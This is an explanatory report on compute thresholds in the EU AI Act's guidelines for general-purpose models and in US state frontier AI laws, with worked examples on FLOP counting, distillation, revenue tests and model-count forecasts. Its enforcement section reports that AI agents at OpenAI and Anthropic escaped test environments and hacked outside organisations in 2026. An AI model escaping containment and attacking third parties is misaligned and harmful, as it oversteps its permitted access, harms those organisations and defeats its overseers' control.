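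## EU guidelines on general-purpose AI models: a number and ten hypotheticals together

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems that companies build with them. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must document how it trained and tested the model, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The developer of a small language model could not easily tell from those words whether the Act covered the model.

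Developers can, however, estimate the computation that went into a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore combine a compute threshold with ten worked hypotheticals. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the duties began to apply. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers or courts. Providers therefore avoid the competing national readings that clinics face over "large scale" data processing.

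### The 10^23 line and its exceptions

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. It emphasises language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It decided against a list of required capabilities because models and their uses vary too much.

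This criterion is only "indicative". A model that meets it but can perform only a narrow set of tasks is out of scope, and a model that misses it but can perform a wide range is in. These are the ten hypotheticals:

| What the model does | Training compute (FLOP) | Does it meet the criterion, according to the Commission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of writing | 10^24 | yes | in scope |
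| Generates text, but cannot perform a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | no, too little compute | out |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | yes | out |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 | yes | out |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10^24 | yes | out |
| Fills in damaged parts of images | 10^24 | yes | out |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | yes | out |
| Generates sound effects and some poor speech | 10^24 | yes | out |
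| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | no, wrong kind of output | out |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 | no, wrong kind of output | out |

The transcription model was trained with ten times the required compute and outputs text, so it meets the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. But it can only turn speech into text. Under the Act, a general-purpose model must be able to perform a wide range of tasks competently, and the compute threshold is only a proxy for that ability. The model is therefore out of scope, and its developer can work this out without asking the Commission.

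This model and the one trained on a broad range of writing both produce text and have the same training compute, so the difference in the result must come from the range of tasks.

Suppose the developer extends the transcription model to translate speech into 40 languages and summarise meetings. It can now perform three kinds of task, or dozens if each language counts separately. If the developer then lets users ask any question about a recording, the model begins to resemble a chatbot. The hypotheticals do not show at what point the model becomes general-purpose, because in each example of an excluded model the Commission assumes that the model can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

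The two text models also differ in more than one way. The excluded one used a hundredth of the compute and is incompetent at most tasks, so comparing them does not help the developer of a competent model below the compute threshold. The general wording covers such a model "exceptionally", but none of the hypotheticals describes one. This gap will matter more as developers learn to get more ability from the same compute.

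Nine of the ten hypotheticals describe models that are excluded. Clor-Proell and Nelson's accounting experiments suggest that readers tend to copy the answer in an example, so this selection could make developers of borderline models too ready to conclude that their models are excluded too. The effect may be small, because all but one of the excluded models are specialised tools that few people would confuse with a chatbot.

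The image examples seem to contain a drafting error. The Commission reasons that the model for increasing image resolution meets the criterion because it generates images. But the criterion requires generating images from text, and this model starts with another image. An earlier draft covered any model that could generate "text and/or images", so the Commission probably changed the criterion and kept the old reasoning. The model is out of scope either way.

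### Why the line rose from 10^22

In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published the earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The draft proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure, and called it a rebuttable presumption.

Both figures come from the same passage in the Act's preamble. It describes models with at least a billion parameters (the numerical values adjusted during training), trained on "a large amount of data", as general-purpose. The preamble does not specify how much data counts as large, so the Commission looked at how much compute developers typically used for models with about a billion parameters.

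For many language models, engineers estimate training compute with the formula C = 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The change therefore raises what counts as a large amount of data tenfold.

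The European Commission explained the change in a footnote. Several of the models on which it had based the lower figure came from academic groups and non-profits that trained them only for research, and the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. This is a reason to exempt certain developers, but it does not show that a model needs 10^23 FLOP to perform a wide range of tasks, since a university's model may be as versatile as a company's.

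Among the eight models behind the final figure, compute also tracks the preamble's description only loosely. One model has 3.8 billion parameters, almost four times the number the preamble mentions, and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22, which is below the line. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its compute is about 1.3 × 10^23, which is above the line.

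The Commission had to revise the hypotheticals along with the threshold. In April, its example of a typical in-scope model had a training compute of 10^23. The final threshold covers only models above 10^23, so the Commission raised the example to 10^24.

The final guidelines also omit a hypothetical about a model trained only on code. The AI Office had suggested that the provider of such a model could rebut the presumption because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines instead state that "text" includes code, so a company with a coding model trained on 5 × 10^23 FLOP meets the criterion and can no longer cite the example that best supported its case. It could still argue that coding is narrow, like transcription. The Commission could answer that people use code to analyse data, run machines and build websites, so a good coding model can do many different things.

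### The 10^25 line

The second, higher line is in the Act itself, and courts must apply it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, because it assumes that a model trained with that much compute has "high-impact capabilities". The model's provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

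The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start. A company that settles on a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March must notify by 15 March, even if training will last until the summer. It must report its estimate to two significant figures and describe its method. A company that expects to stay below the line must keep monitoring its compute.

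With the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the same test used to decide which platforms escaped the Digital Markets Act. The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, so a provider cannot delay them by submitting a weak rebuttal.

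A company can rebut the presumption mainly by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Suppose a company uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on public records in all the EU's official languages, and the model scores far below the leading models on reasoning and coding tests. The company could submit those scores, and the Commission would also consider that the training compute only slightly exceeded the threshold. A company that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have a much harder case to make. If a model scored badly only because its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, the argument would fail, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class.

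The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time, while the numerical threshold stays the same unless it is changed. The threshold will therefore cover more and more models just above it that are not among the most advanced, and their providers should find it easier to rebut the presumption. But the Commission compares a model with its rivals at the time of notification, and the guidelines describe a later reassessment only for models it has designated individually.

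The Commission can include a model below 10^25 by designating it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A Commission FAQ lists a model's autonomy and tool use among the factors that can be decisive. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission can also change the number by delegated act and add benchmarks to it. *Article 51*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can change the 10^23 line more easily, by revising the guidelines.

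### A model just below the line

Suppose a company plans a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10 percent below the line. The company could add about 1.7 trillion tokens before reaching it.

But the European Commission accepts any method of estimation as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. The company's true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The same calculation for other estimates shows how wide the uncertain zone is:

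| Reported estimate (FLOP) | Lowest true value | Highest true value | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^24 | below the line |
| 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 | could be either |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.56 × 10^25 | could be either |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.95 × 10^25 | above the line |

If an estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold. In its draft, the AI Office had presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5 percent. The Commission allowed a wider margin because providers often have to estimate before training is complete.

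The company could instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would perform 9 × 10^24 operations in just over 26 days at 40 percent of peak. If the chips really ran at 45 percent, the total would be about 1.01 × 10^25, and the company would have to notify.

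A company with two defensible estimates, one above the line and one below it, has a reason to report the lower one, much as the printing company in the lease example could choose a higher interest rate. It has to document its assumptions so the Commission can check them later, but the Commission does not explain how it would treat an honest estimate that turned out to be too low. A company planning to use 10^26 FLOP does not face this problem, because even a 30 percent error would leave it far above the line.

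### What counts as training compute

The formula covers only the operations that train the model directly. For the 10^23 line, providers need to count nothing else. For the 10^25 line, the Commission wants them to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Counted towards 10^25 | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
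| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any models whose weights (parameters) the developer merges or reuses | Training the parent model in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

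The European Commission illustrates the rule on synthetic data with an example. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the ten.

The example also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. By analogy with the samples, a developer should count all the attempts, not only the successful ones, because it had to generate the failures to identify the successes.

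The exception for parent models is the most important, because a distilled model can owe much of its ability to computation that the developer leaves out. Suppose a developer has a parent model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. It then trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, of which the parent wrote 1 trillion. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on one, so the factor is 2 instead of 6:

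- Training the parent took 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the developer leaves out.
- Generating the parent's text took 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which it counts.
- Training the student took 6 × 20 billion × 5 trillion = 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which it counts.

The student's total is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of the upper line. Including the parent would bring it to almost four times the line. If the developer had kept only one in ten of the parent's texts, generating them would have taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP and brought the student's total close to the line. If the developer had made all the synthetic data publicly accessible, it could have left out the compute used to generate that data.

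The Commission gave no reason for excluding parent models. One reason may be that a developer distilling somebody else's model often can't know how much compute went into it, but that does not explain why a developer may leave out its own parent model.

The Commission has two other ways to reach such a student. It can designate the student if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or it could argue that the student is not a separate model. In the guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A developer could answer that the student had its own training run. Neither the draft nor the final guidelines include a hypothetical about this, although it would have been one of the most useful to decide.

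### When another company modifies a model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The Commission treats such a company as a new provider only if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, for example, a modifier becomes a provider once it uses more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. A modifier that becomes a provider needs to cover only the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and training summary. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified version is legally presumed to have it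 too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new data takes more compute to add to a larger model. It accepts that few modifications currently meet the test. The threshold also rests on the assumption that how much a model's behaviour changes depends on how much compute the modifier uses. But a company might remove a model's safety training with very little compute, far below the one-third threshold, and this could make the model much more dangerous.

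The 10^25 line leaves another gap. Suppose one company releases the model from the earlier example, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an independent company modifies it using another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the line. But under the indicative tests neither company has to notify, because the original provider stayed below the line and the modifier used less than a third of the original compute.

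The AI Office's April draft covered this case by adding the two amounts if the modifier knew or should have known the original figure. If the sum exceeded 10^25, the draft placed the modifier in the systemic-risk class. The Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the risks of the combined model. The final guidelines have no such test, so the modifier can no longer settle the question by adding the two amounts. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant or designate the model.

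### Possible and documented avoidance

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies the ways companies might minimise their duties under the AI Act. It includes only conduct that complies with the letter of the law but defeats its purpose, and that makes economic sense. A company could place its product outside the Act's scope, fit it into an exemption, or move it into a category with lighter duties.

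Their evidence comes mostly from other industries. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but were not covered by the rules. Yew and colleagues acknowledged that there was little documentation so far of companies avoiding the AI Act. They presented the work in June 2025, before the Commission published the guidelines, so it can't show how developers responded to the final 10^23 line or the counting rules.

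The same approach still helps to find weak points in those rules:

| Possible route | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Train several smaller models and merge them | counts the compute behind all of them |
| Have a contractor do the final training | treats work on the provider's behalf as the provider's own |
| Release a commercial model as "open source" to avoid documentation duties | refuses the exemption if the licence restricts commercial use or large numbers of users |
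| Forbid use in the EU | makes the company that brings the model into the EU its provider |
| Distil a large model into a small one | leaves out the parent's training, but can designate the student |
| Publish the synthetic data | leaves out the compute that generated it |
| Keep developing a model released before 2 August 2025 | gives that model until 2 August 2027 to comply |

The first four answers close fairly obvious loopholes, while the last three leave room for avoidance. Publishing synthetic data has a commercial cost, however, because competitors can use it too. Distillation would be common even without regulation, since small models are cheaper to run. When a distilled model falls below the threshold, the threshold is therefore under-inclusive, but this is not evidence that the developer was trying to avoid it.

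Bunching just below the threshold would be better evidence, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because they often don't know a model's exact training compute. The Commission receives notifications only from providers above 10^25, so the notifications would not reveal a cluster at 9.5 × 10^24. To find one, it would have to request the training records of models below the threshold. Even then, the 30 percent margin would make a cluster hard to interpret, because providers could have either limited their compute or estimated it on the low side.

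The Commission also drew on experts assembled by its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre. Before the duties applied, these experts advised on how to classify models, so their work informed the choice of thresholds but does not show how companies reacted to them. The public evidence that developers game these thresholds is still limited to their incentives and to what happened with leases, mergers and chips.

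### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

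The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked for themselves whether they meet the criteria for either class. Mätzler's firm represents such providers and saw the AI Office take a more cooperative approach before August.

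This reliance on self-assessment worries some campaigners. In an open letter to EU leaders, described in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Their concern applies directly to the 10^25 line, because each provider calculates its own compute and a false figure could keep it out of the class.

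The first serious dispute concerns AI agents' behaviour rather than who the guidelines cover. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

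The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt.

The Commission can reasonably argue that it does. In the guidelines, it counts a model's life from the first large training run, requires providers to manage systemic risks from then on, and expects notification before training is complete. The companies could reply that a model still under test has not reached the market, so the duties had not begun. That reply would be weaker if the agent ran on a model the company had already released. The guidelines list nine examples of putting a model on the market, from offering it through a chatbot to using it internally to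 provide a service, but none involves a model under test.

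## The 10^26 FLOP line in American frontier AI laws

American frontier AI laws also start from training compute, but their line is ten times higher than the EU's line for systemic risk, and a developer cannot rebut it. A general-purpose model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is in scope and one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not, regardless of how well either performs. A second line, $500 million in yearly revenue, determines which developers have the heavier duties.

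### From an executive order to three states

The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required a company developing a model above 10^26 operations to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, writes that no model on the market had used that much compute, and sees no strong technical basis for the figure. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass it in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

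State legislators kept the number. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from that autumn, quotes Newsom asking whether a threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations at all. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which does depend on them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, contains these definitions:

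- A foundation model is an AI model with broad training data, a design meant for general output, and the ability to adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
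- A frontier developer has trained a frontier model or has started to.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York copied these definitions almost word for word in Senate bill *S. 8828*, which rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

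In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that also used 10^26 FLOP. Their July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the compute line but replaces the revenue test.

| | Compute line | Second line | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | none | revoked January 2025 |
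| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue | in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | $500 million revenue | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue | takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | over three years, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | bill, sent to committee in July 2026 |

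The FRONTIER Act has a third tier for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The act would also stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this provision.

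Neither California's nor New York's definitions include worked hypotheticals, although a few would help. For example, a developer might start a run that it expects to reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then abandon it at 8 × 10^25 and release the result. It intended to use enough compute to be a frontier developer, but the model never became a frontier model. In another case, one company might train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another might add 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The model's total exceeds 10^26, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute, so on the most natural reading neither company is one. New York's Department of Financial Services could settle such cases, because the RAISE Act gives it broad power to make rules.

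### Three developers and the revenue test

Here are three invented developers under the California definitions:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | established AI company | two-year-old start-up | retail group |
| Largest model | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP, distilled from another company's frontier model |
| Revenue last year | $8 billion | $60 million | $20 billion |
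| Over 10^26? | yes | yes | no |
| Over $500 million? | yes | no | yes |
| Result | large frontier developer | frontier developer | out of scope |

Developer B must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must report serious safety incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developer A must do all this and also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. In Illinois it will also need a yearly independent audit. Developer C has no duties, because revenue matters only once a company has crossed the compute line.

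In New York's RAISE Act, the revenue test affects penalties as well as duties. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but this penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Developer B must report an incident within 72 hours, but the clause sets no fine if it fails to do so.

This line gives a great deal of legal certainty because companies can look up last year's revenue, but it is a poor proxy for danger. If B's sales reach $700 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 even if it has not changed its model. It would also become one if a company with $2 billion in revenue bought control of it, because the law adds the revenue of affiliates. A minority investment without control would not count, so companies have some room to structure a partnership to avoid the test.

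The legislature chose revenue to spare small companies, but it acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Under the FRONTIER Act, B, whose revenue exceeds $50 million, would be in the large tier if it had also spent $1 billion on AI.

### What New York took out

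The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 drew its lines differently. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was either of two things:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million
- a model made by distilling one of those, at a compute cost of more than $5 million

The duties applied to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the drafters based the threshold on spending because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue.

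Developers had to calculate compute cost from the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. With H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed, as in the EU example, a developer needs about 70 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP:

- At $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million and the model is in scope.
- At $1.40 an hour, it costs $98 million and the model is out.
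- At $1 an hour, a model needs about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million.

The cost floor would therefore have raised the compute line as computing became cheaper. This adjustment would have been automatic, like the indexing of the American merger threshold, but it would have made a developer's duties depend on the price of renting chips.

The distillation clause was meant for companies such as China's DeepSeek, Lapowsky reported in a December 2025 article on the New York governor's attempt to turn the RAISE Act into a copy of California's law. The clause would have covered less than it seems to. Developer C's model cost about $28 million to train at $2 an hour, so it would have been a frontier model. But C would have become a large developer only after spending over $100 million on such models, which would take four of them. Developer B had spent about $280 million on one run, so every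 duty in the act would have applied to it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the cost floor and the distillation clause, and replaced the spending test with the revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Tech:NYC, a technology industry group, welcomed alignment with California as a way to reduce patchwork rules in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

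These reasons concern the act as a whole. Neither the law firms nor Lapowsky report a reason specific to distillation, and the clause may have been removed simply because Hochul wanted to replace the entire text with California's. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained that the change "let China off the hook". Another suspected that attack advertisements from an industry-funded political group had scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson said that the governor judged bills on their merits.

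"Specificity" is a weak objection to the clause itself, because distillation had a definition and a dollar figure. However, the definition covered only smaller models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, and developers could have argued about that phrase. A better objection is that a company training on another model's outputs may not know whether that model crossed 10^26 FLOP.

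### The case for compute, and what has happened to it

In 2024, Heim and Koessler gave the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They argued that compute tracks capability and risk, and that reducing it generally makes a model less capable. They also argued that developers can measure compute cheaply and estimate it before training, that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and that its cost keeps small companies out of scope. They called it an imperfect proxy and wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs.

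Compute is still fairly easy to measure for a developer far from the line. Heim and Koessler accepted that the industry had no standard method, but thought the details unimportant because the compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. The details do matter to a developer with an estimate of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because a different way of counting could put it over the line. The American laws have only one sentence on what to count. That sentence does not mention synthetic data, for which the EU has detailed rules, so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP on training and 3 × 10^25 on generating private training text could argue that it is below the American line.

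Reinforcement learning has made it harder to know a model's total training compute in advance. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because later training usually added about 1 percent, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. American legislators decided to count later training too. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later training could therefore push a model over the line even if its initial run did not. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, then adds rounds of reinforcement learning of 10^25 FLOP each. The model becomes a frontier model during the fourth round, which might come months after its first release.

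Even when all the compute is counted, the total isn't a good guide to a model's ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If those improvements add only 1 percent to the count, the total barely changes while ability rises a lot. This considerably weakens the link between compute and risk, though less so when comparing models whose developers all use the same improvements.

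As Heim and Koessler themselves stated, the claim that a developer must give up capability to reduce compute assumes a given model architecture and training algorithm. Developers can avoid this trade-off in three ways.

Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023 could be matched with 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, an eighth of the American line. Heim and Koessler regarded this as gradual progress, which no developer makes merely to avoid a law. That is true, but the line would still not cover the 2026 model.

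Developer C used distillation to get much of a frontier model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Now that New York has amended its law, none of the definitions covers Developer C's model.

**Computation at the time of use.** Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and Maldonado notes that much of their compute goes into answering each query. Two companies could offer the same model, trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. One might let it work on a problem for five seconds and the other for an hour. The second service might solve far harder problems, but the law treats the two services alike.

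These objections are weaker if the line is meant to cover the first models with a dangerous ability than if it is meant to cover every model that has one. Transformer argued that regulators should watch for dangerous abilities that no model has yet, and that these will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Better algorithms do little to weaken that argument, because the leading developers use them too and still train the largest models. But smaller models later acquire the same abilities, and a line at 10^26 FLOP will not cover them.

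The compute line also spares small companies for now, because few start-ups can pay $140 million for one training run. If the price of computing fell by three-quarters, the same run would cost $35 million and many more could pay for it. Heim and Koessler expected computing prices to fall and gave this as a reason to raise the line over time. Transformer's practical point also remains strong. Without a cheap first test, regulators would have to ask every developer to run expensive evaluations, including thousands whose models are obviously harmless.

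### How many models will cross the line

The most detailed public forecast is from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They used a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research group, and proceeded in five steps:

1. They projected the total compute available for AI. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate analysis of chips and spending suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which comes to about 4.1.
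2. They assigned 40 percent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. They assumed that each year's largest model takes between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute.
4. They divided training compute among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent.
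5. They drew models of each size until the compute ran out, and counted how many exceeded each line.

| Line | Public models, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The April 2025 counts are Epoch AI's estimates. Maldonado reports a later projection by Epoch, in which about 30 notable models will have crossed the 10^26 line by 2027 and more than 200 will have done so by 2030. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it would reach about 56 in 2028. That is towards the lower end of Kumar and Manning's range, so the two forecasts agree reasonably well.

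Both depend on recent trends continuing, and on estimates of compute that many developers don't publish. The database includes only models that meet a test such as high cost, many users or many citations, so Kumar and Manning think their median forecasts are probably too low. But some of the models will be available only in China or elsewhere outside American law.

The forecasts count models, but the state laws put duties on developers. If 20 companies trained those 81 models, regulators would supervise 20 companies, and fewer would meet the revenue test for the heavier duties. The growth is still a problem for a law meant to single out the frontier, because a company that trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2028 may be years behind the leaders.

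### A fixed line and a relative line

Kumar and Manning also considered a line that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. The four-year total would be about 60 models, not far from the fixed line's 81. The main difference is that the number of new models caught each year would grow under the fixed line but stay about the same under the relative one.

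Suppose eight developers each release one model a year. The largest model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year, and the others take 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1 percent as much. Each developer's compute then quadruples every year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^27 |
| Fixed line | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| New models above the fixed line | 3 | 5 | 7 |
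| Relative line, a tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| New models above the relative line | 4 | 4 | 4 |

By the third year the fixed line covers a developer with only 2 percent of the leader's compute. The relative line covers the same four developers throughout, but it leaves out a new model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the third year. That model would have tied for the largest in the world two years earlier, and with better algorithms it is probably more capable than the largest model was then. If the earlier model could help someone build a biological weapon, the new one can too. A relative line therefore suits a law meant to monitor the leading developers much better than one meant to cover every model above some dangerous level of ability.

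It also gives developers less legal certainty. A company that plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the second year is covered, but if a competitor announces a run of 4 × 10^27, the line rises to 4 × 10^26 and the company is no longer covered. If the competitor keeps its run secret, the company can't work out where the line is. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the threshold each January, if it had the leading developers' figures.

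The legislators chose fixed lines with periodic review. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions so that they apply to models and developers at the frontier. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A fixed number works well for these criteria, but it has to change to keep up with the frontier. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

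Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice. The official would have to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If a dangerous ability spread to models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

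### Would anyone know if a developer stayed under the line?

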